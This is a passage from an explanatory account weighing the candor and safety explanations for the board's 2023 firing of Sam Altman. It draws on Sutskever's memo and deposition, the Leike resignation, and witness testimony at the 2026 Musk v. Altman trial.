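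Gizmodo reported a further allegation by Toner, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Here the safety and candor explanations overlap, because she was accusing Altman of dishonesty about the procedures that a board with a safety mission most needed to understand. They overlap less in the dispute over her paper. The paper was about AI safety, but Toner objected to what Altman had told her colleagues afterward.

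Toner had lost her seat when Altman returned, and Hetzner acknowledged that her remarks, taken alone, could look like sour grapes. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, but it had already given its account in the WilmerHale summary. Toner's account and the summary differ sharply in their view of Altman, but they agree that no alarming product or discovery led to the firing. Because they come from opposing sides, their agreement is better evidence against the Q* theory than either account alone. Any YouTuber who had told viewers that Q* got Altman fired now had good reason to issue a correction.

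The interview came soon after two prominent departures from OpenAI's safety staff. Sutskever announced in mid-May that he was leaving, and Jan Leike, who had led the team on controlling superhuman AI with him, resigned within days. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had not received the resources management had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Sutskever, by contrast, said when he left that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI.

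Leike's complaint showed that OpenAI had a real internal dispute over safety, and probably made the safety explanation more convincing to many people. But he had not been a director and did not say why the board had acted. It was also unclear how many former colleagues agreed with him. Vox had reported that month that departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Even so, former employees' earlier silence was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

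### Hagey's account and Sutskever's memo, 2025

Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote an account of the firing for the newspaper in March 2025 and published a biography of Altman the same year. Sutskever had not spoken to her for the article. On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned him under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and read him some of her claims.

Sutskever confirmed Hagey's report that he had been waiting until the makeup of the board would allow Altman's removal. He corrected her claim that he had expected employees to cheer the firing and was astounded when they did not, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Two passages are too few to judge her whole account, but in these two she was more accurate about board politics than about Sutskever's thinking.

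His answers also help explain the timing. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors had left and most of those who remained were not obviously friendly with Altman. This change in the board can explain why a long-standing grievance led to a firing in 2023, even if there was no sudden discovery in the laboratory.

Sutskever had set out his case against Altman in a 52-page memo. He wrote it after discussing Altman with the three outside directors, one of whom, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against one another. Sutskever believed Altman should be fired. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks and thought Altman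 would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them.

Most of this concerned candor and management. Sutskever said Altman had once told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. But one section dealt with OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. In it, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of a matter involving the group and GPT-4 Turbo.

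The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, and that he had not checked her information with Kwon or others named in the memo. The claim that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior also came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view. He also called the firing process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

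Sutskever's testimony describes disagreements with Toner that don't fit the popular picture of a unified safety faction. He called her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he had at one point supported removing her from the board. After the firing, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, but Sutskever thought it definitely would not be.

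That same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The talks suggest that some directors cared much more about the mission than about OpenAI's survival as a company, which fits the safety explanation. But they began after the vote, so they provide little evidence about what led to it.

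### The Musk v. Altman trial, 2026

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, claimed in the lawsuit that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, and his competing AI business could benefit if OpenAI lost, so his lawyers had strong reasons to present Altman as dishonest. However, several witnesses had no obvious wish to help Musk.

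Toner testified by video that the firing had "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her and her colleagues. She also cited Altman's "manipulation of board processes" and complaints from two of his senior managers, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

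McCauley gave a similar account. In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors doubted "that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and had heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. She connected this with safety more directly than Toner did, saying that doubts about the board's control over the business were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article, added to Toner's story about her paper that Altman had allegedly misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

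The evidence about ChatGPT's launch also became stronger. Toner now said that she first heard of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. This does not quite match her earlier remark about Twitter, but in both versions Altman did not tell the board in advance. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the whole board had objected to the lack of communication. She is a less independent witness than the others. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) noted that she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The launch is mainly evidence for the candor explanation, because the directors complained that nobody had consulted them, not that ChatGPT was dangerous.

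Murati's testimony is especially useful because she criticized Altman but had wanted him to remain chief executive. She said he told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive. She also said she had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully and had supported his return because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Murati also gave the clearest example of how concerns about safety and candor overlapped. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported her testimony that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had described the same incident in his memo, but he had relied on Murati for it, so both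 accounts come from her, though she was the person Altman had allegedly misled.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's reported testimony does not establish that, and Sutskever had said he did not know. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts that Molo had asked him to assume.

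In testimony quoted by Slashdot, Murati said her issue with Altman was about his "creating chaos". She did not present it as a dispute over safety. Her remark complicates the use of the GPT-4 Turbo incident as proof of the safety explanation, because she is the main witness to that incident.

Sutskever testified on 11 May that the way Altman behaved would get in the way of any ambitious aim, and he counted building AGI safely among them, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). So he saw the dishonesty as a safety problem, but safety was only one of several problems it caused. He valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a reason not to damage the company, although he now ran a competing startup. He said he had changed sides in November 2023 and signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to keep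 the company from being destroyed. His public regret that week was therefore not a withdrawal of his accusations.

Altman testified the next day and disputed the descriptions of him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. The messages that attracted the most attention online were texts between Altman and Murati during the crisis. He asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." They were discussing his chances of returning as chief executive, and the exchange does not show why he had lost the job.

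The jury heard separate evidence about safety at OpenAI after the crisis. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, said she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. She left after OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team. Like Leike's resignation, her account supports the view that safety work lost influence at the company, but she had no part in the board's decision.

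On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had brought his claims too late under the statute of limitations. The jury did not decide whether Altman had misled the board.
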